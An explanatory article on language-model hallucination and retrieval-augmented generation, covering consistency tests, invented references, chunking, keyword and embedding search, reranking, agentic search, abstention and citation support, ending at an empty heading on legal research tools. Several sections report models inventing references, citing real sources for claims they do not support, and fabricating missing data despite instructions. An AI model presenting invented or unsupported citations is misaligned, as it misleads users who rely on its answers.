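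The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but they were consistently right, across both the variants and the repeated attempts, on only 80.5% to 92.4% of groups. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon. The least consistent of the 18 models had a gap of 80.1 percentage points between the share of groups it solved at least once and the share it solved consistently.

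A small error rate is enough to produce such a gap. If a model has a 98% chance of being right on each independent attempt, it has a 92% chance of being right four times in a row and an 82% chance of being right ten times in a row. This matters for an automated system that relies on many simple steps.

The exam probably overstates how often models fail at simple tasks. Kelly and colleagues started with questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four attempts, then chose those where a failure would look absurd. About 73% of the wrong answers were in visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. Many of these errors are misreadings of a picture rather than invented facts.

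Abstaining does little to help here. If a model is right 98% of the time and can't tell which 2% it will get wrong, it should answer every question as long as the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 49 times the reward for a right one. Reducing the errors requires making the model better at the task or having someone check its answers.

### Invented references

Invented references are a useful test case because a reference either exists or doesn't. In 2023, Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, write short literature reviews and searched for every work it cited. They found that 55% of the references were fake. Queen and Zou repeated the test on newer models in *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026). They found that invented references had become rare in answers from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, though some other models still produce them.

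This was one of 50 well-known findings about language models that they retested on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. They called a finding expired if the trend across models had fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. 44% had expired, including invented references and miscounted letters. Another 34% had weakened but not expired, including hallucinations in niche subjects and invented names of software packages.

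The pattern fits the distinction Kalai and colleagues draw between errors from a poor model and errors on facts that appear only once in the training text. A better model should recall most published papers, while obscure facts stay hard to learn. But newer models may have started leaving references out more often, which would have the same effect on the count.

Bias has been more persistent than hallucination. Social biases have weakened but remain, and models favour certain numbers more strongly than before when asked for a random one. A model can therefore stop hallucinating and still make biased choices.

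Researchers at Columbia University and elsewhere found that the rate of fabricated references in biomedical papers had increased more than twelvefold since 2023 (The Decoder, *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*). They consider language models a likely cause. Many of the fabricated references appear in review articles, which clinical guidelines draw on, so the researchers want publishers to check references automatically before publication.

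By June 2026, a public tracker had counted 1,598 US court cases involving citations made up by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier, according to Voss. Voss doesn't name the tracker, so the exact count may be unreliable. In one case, two lawyers had to pay more than $110,000 for filing briefs with 15 non-existent cases and eight invented quotations.

These increases can happen even if models are getting better. The court figure is a count of cases, not an error rate, and it rises if more lawyers use AI or if judges and opponents check citations more carefully. Some authors use older or weaker models, and documents can appear long after they were written. Even a low error rate puts errors in many long documents. If each reference had a 0.5% chance of being invented (an illustrative figure), a brief with 30 references would have a 14% chance of containing at least one fake.

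So far, the people who submit the documents have mostly faced the consequences of these errors. Deloitte Australia, for example, refunded part of the fee for a government report costing about 440,000 Australian dollars after readers found made-up academic references in it. Developers may start to face consequences too. In May 2026, a Munich court held Google directly liable for harmful false statements in its AI Overview because it considered the summaries Google's own statements, not search results. If other courts rule the same way, developers will have a financial reason to prefer that models abstain rather than answer wrongly, even if leaderboards still reward guessing.

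## How grounding in retrieved sources works

A model that outputs "I don't know" when asked for a restaurant's opening year avoids an error but doesn't answer the question. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) can supply the answer by letting the model take the year from a retrieved passage instead of relying on its training.

The developer carries out the first three steps below in advance, and the system repeats the others for every question. Simple systems skip rewriting the question and reranking.

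| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Main design choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and clean | Available documents | A collection to search | Which sources to trust |
| Split | Documents | Passages | Length, and how much context to keep |
| Index | Passages | Keyword lists, embeddings or both | Matching words or meaning |
| Form the query | The user's question | One or more searches | Whether to rewrite the question |
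| Retrieve | Query and index | A shortlist | How many passages to fetch |
| Rerank | Question and shortlist | A better order | Accuracy against cost |
| Build the prompt | Question and best passages | The prompt | How many passages to include |
| Generate and cite | The prompt | An answer with references | Whether the model may use its memory |

### Preparing the sources

Errors in the collection can become errors in the answers, so cleaning includes removing duplicates and outdated versions. If a collection holds both the old and the new opening hours of a restaurant, a search can easily return the old ones, because the two texts are almost identical. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a test collection that imitates this problem. Of its 511,959 documents from a fictional company, 7.7% are either misfiled or near-copies with outdated facts.

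Splitting documents into short passages makes the search more precise, but a passage can lose its context. "It has served dinner since 1974" is useless if the restaurant's name was in the previous paragraph. A simple remedy is to put the document's title at the start of every passage. *When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?* (Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of splitting documents, and adding the title worked well in most settings. Plain splitting by length or by sentence did nearly as well.

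More elaborate methods were rarely worth the extra processing time. In one, a language model writes an introduction to each passage explaining how it fits into the document. At 100 tokens per second, the model would need about six weeks to process a million documents.

*A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity* (2026) is more favourable to complex methods. It tested 36 strategies and found that following a document's structure, or adapting the passage length, often worked better than using fixed lengths. The two results may differ because the studies used different documents, since a manual has headings that mark useful boundaries and many web pages don't. Developers often let neighbouring passages overlap so that no fact gets cut in half, but Bennani (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, found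 no measurable benefit from overlap.

### Searching by words and by meaning

A keyword index lists the passages that contain each word. The standard ranking formula, BM25, scores each passage by the words it shares with the query. Rare words add more to the score than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and the formula corrects for the passage's length.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. A neural network computes it in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system embeds all passages in advance and the question when it arrives, then usually compares them by cosine similarity:

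similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q and d are the embeddings of the question and the passage. Their dot product, q · d, is found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results, and |q| and |d| are the lengths of the two vectors. A similarity of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

Suppose a user asks "When did Trattoria Bellanova open?" about an invented restaurant, and the collection has three passages:

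- A: "Trattoria Bellanova has served dinner in the North End since 1974."
- B: "Trattoria Bellanova is open from Tuesday to Sunday."
- C: "The Harbor Grill has served lunch since 1971."

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers with no readable meaning. The embeddings in this example have three, which measure how much a text concerns Bellanova, a founding date and daily service. The question's embedding is (2, 2, 0). Its similarity to passage A is (4 + 4 + 0) / (2.83 × 3), or about 0.94.

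| Passage | Embedding | Similarity | Words shared with the question | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 2, 1) | 0.94 | 2 | 0.0325 |
| B | (2, 0, 2) | 0.50 | 3 | 0.0323 |
| C | (0, 2, 1) | 0.63 | 0 | 0.0161 |

The keyword search puts B first because B also contains "open", though in another sense. The embedding search ranks A first but puts C, which is about a different restaurant, above B. Many systems therefore use both, which is called hybrid search. The last column merges the two rankings with reciprocal rank fusion, a common method that adds up 1/(60 + rank) over the lists in which a passage appears. A is first by meaning and second by keywords, so it gets 1/61 + 1/62. If the system keeps the top two passages, it keeps A and B and drops C, which contains the misleading year.

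Neither BM25 nor embedding search is always better alone. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) replaced their embedding search with BM25. Accuracy on a set of general questions fell from 44.0% to 31.8%, but BM25 did slightly better on claims about named people and things. When Wang and colleagues tested both methods on the full company collection, BM25 scored 50.5 out of 100 and embeddings scored 29.9. That gap probably overstates the weakness of embeddings, because the embedding model was small and the collection included many documents that were close in meaning to the right one but factually wrong. But BM25 stayed ahead when the researchers reworded the questions.

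Embeddings also have a mathematical limit. Suppose that for every possible set of k passages out of n, some question should score those k above all others by at least 2γ. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove that an embedding of d numbers can achieve this only if

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

where C(n, k) is the number of such sets. Each set needs its own question vector, any two of these vectors must be at least 2γ apart, and only so many vectors that far apart fit into d dimensions. For a score gap of 0.2, returning any 100 of a million passages takes at least 425 dimensions, and returning any 1,000 takes at least 3,296. Web search mostly uses fewer than 1,000, and the largest embeddings in research have about 4,096.

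No real search engine has to return every possible set, so the theorem alone doesn't show that embeddings fail in practice. The accompanying test is more worrying. It uses 46 short texts listing what people like and questions such as "Who likes apples?", each of which is answered by two of the texts. Twelve dimensions are enough in principle, yet even the best embedding models found less than 60% of the right texts with their top two results. In a version with 50,000 texts, BM25 was almost perfect. But when the researchers replaced the liked things with synonyms in the small version, BM25's score fell by 89% and a leading embedding model's by 39%. These results are a good argument for hybrid search.

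### From the question to a shortlist

A user's question can make a poor search query. "When did it open?" omits a name given earlier in the conversation, so a language model may rewrite the question to include it before the search. Another technique, HyDE, has the model write a short answer from memory and then searches for passages that resemble it. This answer often resembles the right passage more than the question does. It may give the wrong year, but the system uses it only to search.

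Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, measured the effect of query rewriting with nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when relevant documents are near the top of the first ten results. Rewriting with HyDE raised the score from 66.2 to 81.1 for claims to check against Wikipedia, but lowered it from 45.8 to 42.8 for questions from a grammar forum. Letting the model decide when and how to rewrite the query gave the highest average score across four datasets.

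The next choice is how many passages to fetch. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) used questions that each require two to four facts from different news articles. The top ten passages included at least one necessary fact for 82% of the questions, but all the necessary facts for only 19%. Fetching more passages helps find the missing facts but makes the prompt longer. In Bennani's tests with a small Mistral model, answer quality fell once the passages exceeded about 2,500 tokens.

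Reranking lets a system search widely and still keep the prompt short. The system might fetch 100 passages, then use a slower, more accurate model to pick the best five. An embedding model processes the question and the passage separately, whereas a reranker known as a cross-encoder reads them together and gives the pair a relevance score. It could, for example, give a low score to passage C because it is about the wrong restaurant. *Transforming LLMs into Efficient Cross-Encoders via Knowledge Distillation for RAG Reranking* (2026) points out that a cross-encoder needs a separate pass for every candidate. This makes it too slow to run on a whole collection.

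The benefit of reranking search results with a language model depends on the question. In *The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026), reranking the results of a strong embedding search raised nDCG@10 from 22.3 to 35.1 on BRIGHT, a benchmark in which finding the right document takes reasoning. On BEIR, a benchmark of more ordinary searches, the embedding search scored 63.1 alone, and the best reranked combination scored 60.3.

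### The prompt, the answer and the citation

For the Bellanova question, the final prompt could look like this:

> Use only the passages below to answer, and give the number of the passage that supports your answer. If neither contains the answer, say that you don't know.
>
> Passage 1 (restaurant's history page): Trattoria Bellanova has served dinner in the North End since 1974.
>
> Passage 2 (restaurant's contact page): Trattoria Bellanova is open from Tuesday to Sunday.
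>
> Question: When did Trattoria Bellanova open?

The model can now answer "In 1974 (passage 1)", and the software can turn the passage number into a link. Even if the model's prior is spread over many years, it can copy the right year from the prompt. The model learned the general skill of reading from an enormous amount of text, so it doesn't matter how often this fact appeared in training. The lower bound on errors about facts seen once in training concerns recall, so it doesn't limit how well a model can read such a fact from its prompt.

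Telling the model to use only the retrieved passages is a design choice. The system built by Lewis and colleagues had no such rule, and it correctly answered 11.8% of the general questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. This helps if the aim is to answer as many questions as possible, but it leaves some answers without a source, which a hospital or law firm may not accept.

Asking for citations can also make answers more accurate. Banerjee and colleagues had models find facts in texts of up to a million characters and give the line numbers they relied on. At lengths from 300,000 to 900,000 characters, asking for line numbers raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models by 9 to 19 percentage points, perhaps because it makes a model locate the evidence before answering. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, did not improve.

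### The original formula

In the 2020 version of RAG, the model did not read several passages together. It wrote an answer from each passage separately, and the system combined the probabilities:

p(y|x) = Σ p(z|x) p(y|x,z)

Here x is the question, y an answer and z a retrieved passage. The sum covers the top passages, usually five or ten. The retriever's probability p(z|x) is proportional to exp(d(z) · q(x)), where d(z) is the passage's embedding and q(x) is the question's, so a closer match between the two gives a higher probability.

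Suppose the retriever gives passages A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The generator gives the answer "1974" a probability of 0.95 after reading A, 0.20 after reading B and 0.05 after reading C (all illustrative figures). The total is then

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.605

A variant calculated this sum for every token, so one answer could draw on several passages. The collection was Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. Lewis and colleagues trained the generator and the question embeddings together, which increased the weight of passages that made the right answer more likely. People who compared RAG's output with that of a similar model without retrieval found RAG more factual in 42.7% of cases and less factual in 7.1%.

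Most current systems combine a ready-made search engine with a ready-made language model and place all the selected passages in one prompt. The model then computes p(y|x, z₁, …, z_k) directly, without summing over passages. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) describes Fusion-in-Decoder, a 2021 method that let the generator attend to several passages at once, as an important step in this direction. A model that can do this can answer whether Bellanova is older than the Harbor Grill, which requires both passages A and C. But the passages no longer have explicit weights, so it is harder to tell how much each one influenced the answer.

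### Agents that search repeatedly

A fixed pipeline searches once, even if the results are poor. In agentic search, the language model reads the results, decides whether they are sufficient, and writes another query if they are not. One instruction reproduced in *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (2026) lets the model search any number of times and answer once it needs no more information. Developers can also set a limit. The agents in *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions* (2026) are shown how many searches and tokens they have left.

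This is most useful when the first search can't succeed because the question doesn't resemble the text that answers it. A maths problem, for example, may share no words with the theorem that solves it. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built for such tasks at the chip maker NVIDIA. The agent starts with the results of an ordinary search, rephrases the query or breaks it into parts, and submits a ranked list of documents. If it fails midway, the system merges the results so far by reciprocal rank fusion.

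With the best models, the agent raised nDCG@10 by an average of 8.7 points over a single search with the same embeddings. But it took 107 seconds per query instead of 0.67 and read about 764,000 tokens. That delay may be acceptable for a research report, but it is probably too long for a quick lookup such as a restaurant's opening hours.

Ferrazzi and colleagues got a less favourable result on finance and grammar questions. Their agent scored 43.9 on average, below both a single plain search (45.5) and a fixed pipeline with rewriting and reranking (49.5). The agent searched again in only about 10% of cases, and when it did, 53% of the documents were the same as before. An agent is only worth using if it detects a poor result and tries something different. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026), which describes a system for a scientific facility, advises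 organisations to invest in reranking before adding agents.

The agent's search tool matters as well. Wang and colleagues gave the same model either plain file tools, for browsing folders and looking for exact text, or a BM25 search. The scores below are for 150 questions:

| Method | 1,144 documents | 511,959 documents | Tokens per question, large collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One BM25 search | 81.3 | 54.8 | 5,800 |
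| Agent with file tools | 87.1 | 36.9 | 895,000 |
| Agent with BM25 | 90.1 | 69.4 | 101,000 |

In the small collection, the agent can find the right document by browsing. In the large one, it often never reaches that document because its tools don't rank the whole collection by relevance. With BM25 ranking, the agent does much better than a single search but uses about 17 times as many tokens.

### Databases and knowledge graphs

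Retrieved passages are a poor basis for questions such as "How many Italian restaurants in Boston open on Mondays?", because the top five passages can't give a total for the city. A database can count the matching rows exactly. The language model translates the question into a query, usually in SQL, the database runs it, and the model puts the result into words.

When a language model answers questions by querying a database, it can invent column names, links between tables or filters instead of facts, according to *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026). The database rejects a column that doesn't exist, but a valid query with the wrong filter returns a precise number that answers a different question. Many of these errors occur because the model was never given the relevant definitions, such as whether a café with three pasta dishes counts as Italian.

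A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, for example "Maria Conti – owns – Trattoria Bellanova". It suits questions that require following several links, such as which other restaurants Bellanova's owner runs. Some graphs come from existing databases, while GraphRAG methods usually use a language model to extract the links from documents.

Results for graphs have mostly been disappointing so far. In *Is GraphRAG Needed?* (2026), searching a ready-made graph without comparing meaning put a right result first for only about 14% of questions. The best graph system in the study added an embedding search. *LinearRAG* (2025) reports that graph methods retrieve more of the necessary evidence but also more irrelevant text.

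Building a graph from documents also takes a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues used 724 million tokens to build a graph of 131,876 documents with a method called HippoRAG 2. The method scored 41.0, against 55.2 for BM25, which needs no language model to build its index. They estimate that another method, LightRAG, would take about four years to process the full collection on a single server setup. Graphs may still be worthwhile for questions about causes and faults. The study of the scientific facility found signs of this but describes them as a hypothesis.

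### Long prompts instead of retrieval

Some models accept a million tokens or more, so a developer can put an entire small collection of documents into the prompt. This removes the risk that a search will miss the right passage, and the model sees each passage with its surrounding text. Banerjee and colleagues tested this approach with questions that were each about one of eleven research papers. Five leading models all did better with the complete papers than with retrieved paragraphs, by 5 to 13 points out of 100. The questions identified the right paper only by an author's name or a few words of its title, which a single paragraph often lacks. The size of the advantage is uncertain because only 38 of the questions were answerable.

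The same researchers report larger gaps on news questions, such as 86% against 60% for GPT-5. They note that this comparison is less fair because the long prompt always included the right articles, while the retrieval system had to find them among 609.

Strong models did better with long prompts in other tests too. In *SagaScale* (2026), which asks questions about whole novels, GPT-4.1 and the Gemini 2.5 models did better with the full text than any model did with agentic search. Accuracy was lower for longer books with every method. *Route Before Retrieve* (2026) summarises an earlier benchmark, LaRA, in which long prompts were better for reasoning and comparison, and retrieval was better at getting models to refuse questions that the text didn't answer.

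The main drawback is cost, because the model has to process the whole collection for every question. A prompt of 200,000 tokens is about 34 times as long as the 5,800 tokens that a BM25 search used per question. Providers often charge less for text that stays the same between questions, but even at a tenth of the usual price, the rate in El Assadi and colleagues' calculations, the long prompt would cost over three times as much. A collection of 600 million tokens, such as the fictional company's, doesn't fit into any of these prompts. For large collections, a sensible compromise is to search for the right documents and then give them to the model in full.

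### Choosing from a verified list

If the answer must consist of items from a known set, the system can give the model that set and restrict the answer to it. Chen and colleagues did this in their restaurant study, which covered 304 neighbourhoods in five American cities. For each neighbourhood, they collected all the food-related places within five kilometres of its centre and drew 100 at random. The prompt gave the name and address of each of these places, since two can share a name, and the model had to select exactly ten.

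Instructing the model to use only names on the list doesn't guarantee that it will. The software can check every name afterwards and reject any that isn't listed. It can also block every token that can't continue a listed name, by setting the token's probability to zero as the model writes. If only two listed names begin with "La", a name that the model starts with "La" can only become one of those two. The software can also number the entries and accept only those numbers as answers.

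The person who compiles the list makes part of the choice. A random draw gives every nearby place the same chance of being considered, but it can leave out the best one. A list of the 100 most-reviewed places would exclude most small restaurants before the model chose.

### Keeping the sources up to date

A developer can update a retrieval system without retraining the model. Lewis and colleagues demonstrated this with 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. They asked the same model who held each office, using a copy of Wikipedia from one date or the other:

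| | Correct for 2016 office holders | Correct for 2018 office holders |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia from 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| Wikipedia from 2018 | 12% | 68% |

Changing the documents was therefore enough to change most of the answers, and an outdated collection produced outdated answers.

Updating the index takes little computation if the system only has to split a new document, embed it and add it to the keyword index. It takes much more if a language model also has to write an introduction to every passage or rebuild part of a graph. Caspari and colleagues warn that such methods can make it impractical to re-index large collections that change often. Switching to a new embedding model also requires embedding every passage again, because the numbers from different models aren't comparable.

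How often stored information needs updating depends on how quickly it changes. A weekly update is enough for the year a restaurant opened, but to say whether the restaurant has a free table tonight, the system has to query the booking database when the user asks.

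## Where grounded answers still go wrong

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, with web search, correctly answered 95.1% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA. About 3% of the test is probably faulty, so there is little room for improvement. But when the researchers asked for longer answers with sources, the best system they tested still got about 30% of its claims wrong or failed to support them, even with web search.

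These errors have several causes, and a remedy for one often doesn't help with the others. The search may miss the right passage or return passages that don't settle the question, and the model answers anyway. The source may contradict what the model learned in training, or the source itself may be wrong. The model may also misread a good source, or cite a real one for a claim that isn't in it.

### When the search misses the passage

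Search is most likely to miss necessary facts when they are spread across several documents. In the news test by Banerjee and colleagues, search found only some of the necessary facts for most questions, so the model had relevant text but not enough for a full answer.

A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the search or the model was at fault. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) therefore describes a test that also records what the search returned, where the system reveals it. The test counts a wrong answer as a search failure if the retrieved text lacks the answer, and as a model failure if the text contains the answer but the model didn't use it. Mistakes by the judges form a separate category. In pilot runs, a third of one commercial product's failures were refusals to answer even though the retrieved text contained the answer, so better search would not have helped with those.

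This kind of sorting depends on an accurate record of which documents are relevant, and nobody can label every document in a large collection. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) rechecked cases in a conversational test that were labelled as having no relevant search results. That label was right 68% of the time at first, but only 10% of the time with better search, which found good passages that nobody had labelled. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered correctly from some of these passages when, according to the labels, it should have declined.

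### When the passages don't settle the question

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls retrieved text sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille this weekend.

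A system can check for sufficiency before it answers, because applying this definition doesn't require knowing the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged sufficiency correctly for 93% of 115 human-labelled examples. Under this definition, a text can also be sufficient but wrong, such as a passage that clearly states the wrong opening year.

Joren and colleagues used this check to sort questions from three standard tests. In one test, where each question combines two to four facts, 55.4% of the questions came with insufficient text. Retrieved text also made models less likely to decline to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of the questions without it and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. Part of this drop is the intended benefit of retrieval, since the models could answer more questions correctly. But when the text was insufficient, models tended to give a wrong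 answer more often than they declined.

Refusing to answer whenever the text is insufficient would throw away many right answers, because leading models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Sometimes the text filled a gap in what the model partly knew, and sometimes the question had only two possible answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency check with the model's own confidence to predict which answers were wrong, and withheld those most likely to be wrong. Among the remaining answers, the share of right ones rose by 2% to 10% for the Gemini, GPT and Gemma models, though for one model on one test the sufficiency check added nothing. Google Research's *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* also suggests retrieving more text or reranking it, which could let a system answer questions it would otherwise refuse.

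Those models are about two years old, and some newer ones do very well on the simplest version of the problem. In *HALC-Bench*, a test last updated in August 2026, Dilmegani asked models for a figure that a long document doesn't contain. Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, scored 100% and GPT-5.5 scored 98.1%, but Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 81.4%.

The problem gets harder when something on the page looks like the answer. In September 2026, *Calling the AI bluff*, from the marketplace Earn Honest Dollar, tested 16 models on web pages that lacked a requested item but contained a decoy, such as "Was $493.00" on a page without a current price. Models told to leave missing items blank and not to guess still made up 20.2% of them, compared with 70.7% without those instructions. Each model ran only once, on a few dozen pages, so the ranking of models means little, but an effect this large is unlikely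 to be chance. Adding such instructions is also the easiest remedy in this area, though it doesn't work for every product. One paid extraction service, given the same instructions, made up 24 of 36 missing items.

Some questions are only partly answerable. The sources may give a restaurant's opening year but not the name of its first chef, so a model asked for both should give the year and decline to name the chef. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tests questions like this, for which neither "answerable" nor "unanswerable" is an accurate label.

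Even a refusal can contain a false statement. If a restaurant added a dish last week and a diner asks about it, a model might reply that the restaurant doesn't serve it, when "I don't know" would have been safer and true. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models on questions that only newer pages could answer. The models wrongly denied the premise in 32.4% of their responses without retrieval, 13.8% with one search and 17.5% with repeated searches.

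### How search and abstention combine

A simple formula shows how much abstention matters once a system has search:

total error = r × m + (1 − r) × g

Suppose, for illustration, that the search finds the right passage for 90% of questions, the model misreads 3% of those passages, and it answers wrongly 60% of the time when the search misses. The overall error rate is then 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.087, or 8.7%. Search misses occur on a tenth of the questions but cause more than two thirds of the errors.

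| Change | Search succeeds | Wrong answers when it misses | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 60% | 8.7% |
| Better search | 95% | 60% | 5.9% |
| More abstention | 90% | 10% | 3.7% |
| Both | 95% | 10% | 3.4% |

Training the model to report search misses helps more than halving their number. To reach 3.7% through better search alone, the developer would have to raise the search success rate to almost 99%.

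The formula does not count the right answers lost when a cautious system declines to answer. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a test in Japanese and English, measured how often models declined although they had enough information. A large Qwen model did so on 12% of the questions, a rate the paper calls moderate, and smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B tended to decline too often. If the more cautious system in the example also declined 12% of the questions for which the search had succeeded, it would lose about 10.5 right answers per 100 questions and avoid about 5.3 wrong ones. This is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least twice as much harm as a right answer does good.

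### When the source and the model's memory disagree

A model can answer from its prior, meaning what it learned in training, even when retrieval returns the right passage. With a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, the model built by Lewis and colleagues still named the 2016 office holder in 12% of cases. Some of these errors may have come from the retrieved text rather than the model's memory, since an article about an office often mentions former holders too. The prior-driven errors in the name-swapping test by Elbouanani and colleagues are a clearer case, because the sentence contained all the evidence and only the name changed.

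Following the source may not always be the best policy for a model. Suppose, for illustration, that the source is right 95% of the time, the model's memory is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Only the source is right in 0.95 × 0.30 = 28.5% of cases, and only memory is right in 0.05 × 0.70 = 3.5%. So when exactly one of them is right, it is the source 89% of the time. For national capitals, where the model's memory might be right 99% of the time, it would instead be memory 84% of the time. Following the source works best for recent or obscure facts, which are also the ones people most need retrieval for.

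*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models on tampered sources. The models received five passages for each of 1,000 questions. In one version, a single passage gave a plausible but wrong answer in place of the right one, and the other four contained no answer. The models were supposed to notice this and decline to answer, but telling them to abstain was not enough. By contrast, *When the Knowledge Runs Out* reports that such an instruction works well when the evidence is missing. It also cites a benchmark by Zhang and Wu in which models answered too readily when the evidence conflicted.

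However, the tampering test is hard for a model to pass. A model that never learned the right answer can't tell the altered passage from a genuine one, and the passage counts as sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition. Only a conflict with the model's memory or another source could reveal the change, and the other passages didn't contain the answer. This suggests that the defence has to come partly from the system around the model, which could, for example, retrieve several independent sources.

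### When the source itself is wrong

Sources are often wrong even when nobody has tampered with them. For example, Google's AI Overview cited an April Fool's article about bees as fact. Invented clinical evidence on product pages, by contrast, is planted for commercial reasons. Outdated copies of a page are a more ordinary problem.

When a source is wrong or out of date, citing it may make matters worse, because a reader who follows the link will find that the page does say what the model reported. Telling the model to use only the supplied text also prevents it from using what it learned in training to catch the error. The main remedies are therefore to choose trustworthy sources, remove old versions and date each page before the model answers, so that it can favor newer pages.

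### When the model misreads a good source

Joren and colleagues found that models also answered incorrectly when the retrieved text was sufficient. Some answers were marked wrong because the text disagreed with the test's official answer. In other cases, the model combined the facts incorrectly, for example on questions that required arithmetic or several steps.

The small models in the tampering study had similar trouble with untampered passages. Of the answers they gave with good passages, only 56.9% exactly matched the right one. Replacing two of the five passages with irrelevant ones lowered this only to 54.9%, so irrelevant text was clearly not the main problem. Exact matching counts some correct answers as wrong because of their wording, so the real error rate is lower.

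Medicine offers another example of errors that more documents may not fix. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), Kim, Jeong and colleagues had physicians examine the errors that remained after models reasoned step by step. The physicians attributed 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events, not to missing knowledge. Step-by-step reasoning did raise Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 87.6% to over 97%.

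### When the citation doesn't support the claim

A model in the *HalluHard* project stated that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the paper that introduced the test. The paper exists and the citation was correct in every detail, but the paper emphasises that the test's answers should not change over time. A reader who only checked that the paper was real would have missed the error.

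Fan and colleagues designed their test to catch this. It has 950 opening questions, 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another model asks a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so every conversation has three turns. The tested model must cite sources for its factual claims. Outside programming, they sampled up to five claims from each answer and counted a claim as a hallucination if the reference was wrong or the source didn't support the claim. In programming, they counted a whole answer as a hallucination if it used a package or function that doesn't exist.

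The table shows the hallucination rates of the two models they tested both with and without web search:

| Subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
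| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search helped most with research papers and medical guidelines. It did not help GPT-5.2 in law or Claude in programming, and both rates rose slightly. The models date from 2025 and the questions were deliberately hard, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a current chatbot misleads an ordinary user, and the differences between columns are more informative.

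For the research questions, the researchers also separated the two ways a citation can fail:

| Model | Wrong reference | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search therefore eliminated most invented references, but left many real references attached to claims they didn't support. One reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the links they found, so they may have written about a paper after seeing only a search result or an abstract. Claude's advantage may come partly from its choice of sources, since it cited more encyclopaedias and GPT-5.2 cited more research papers. An encyclopaedia article is easier to read and summarise correctly, but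 may be a less useful citation for a specialist.

Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation, probably because the model relies on its own earlier text. A user who spots a false reference may do better to start a new conversation. Programming conversations, by contrast, had fewer hallucinations in later turns, as the questions narrowed from building something to fixing a particular function.

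On the legal questions without search, more reasoning helped GPT-5.2 but not Claude. GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 25.7% at the highest setting, which was lower than its rate with search at the default setting. Claude's rate stayed around 45% at every setting. Longer reasoning also led to more claims and references per answer, which created more opportunities for error.

Fan and colleagues then asked 350 short questions to find out when models decline to answer. The models were more likely to decline when an artwork or paper was invented than when it was real but obscure. This fits the earlier evidence that a familiar name can switch off Claude's default of declining. A system therefore most needs to search when a subject is real but obscure, which is also when it is least likely to detect that need.

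### Legal research tools

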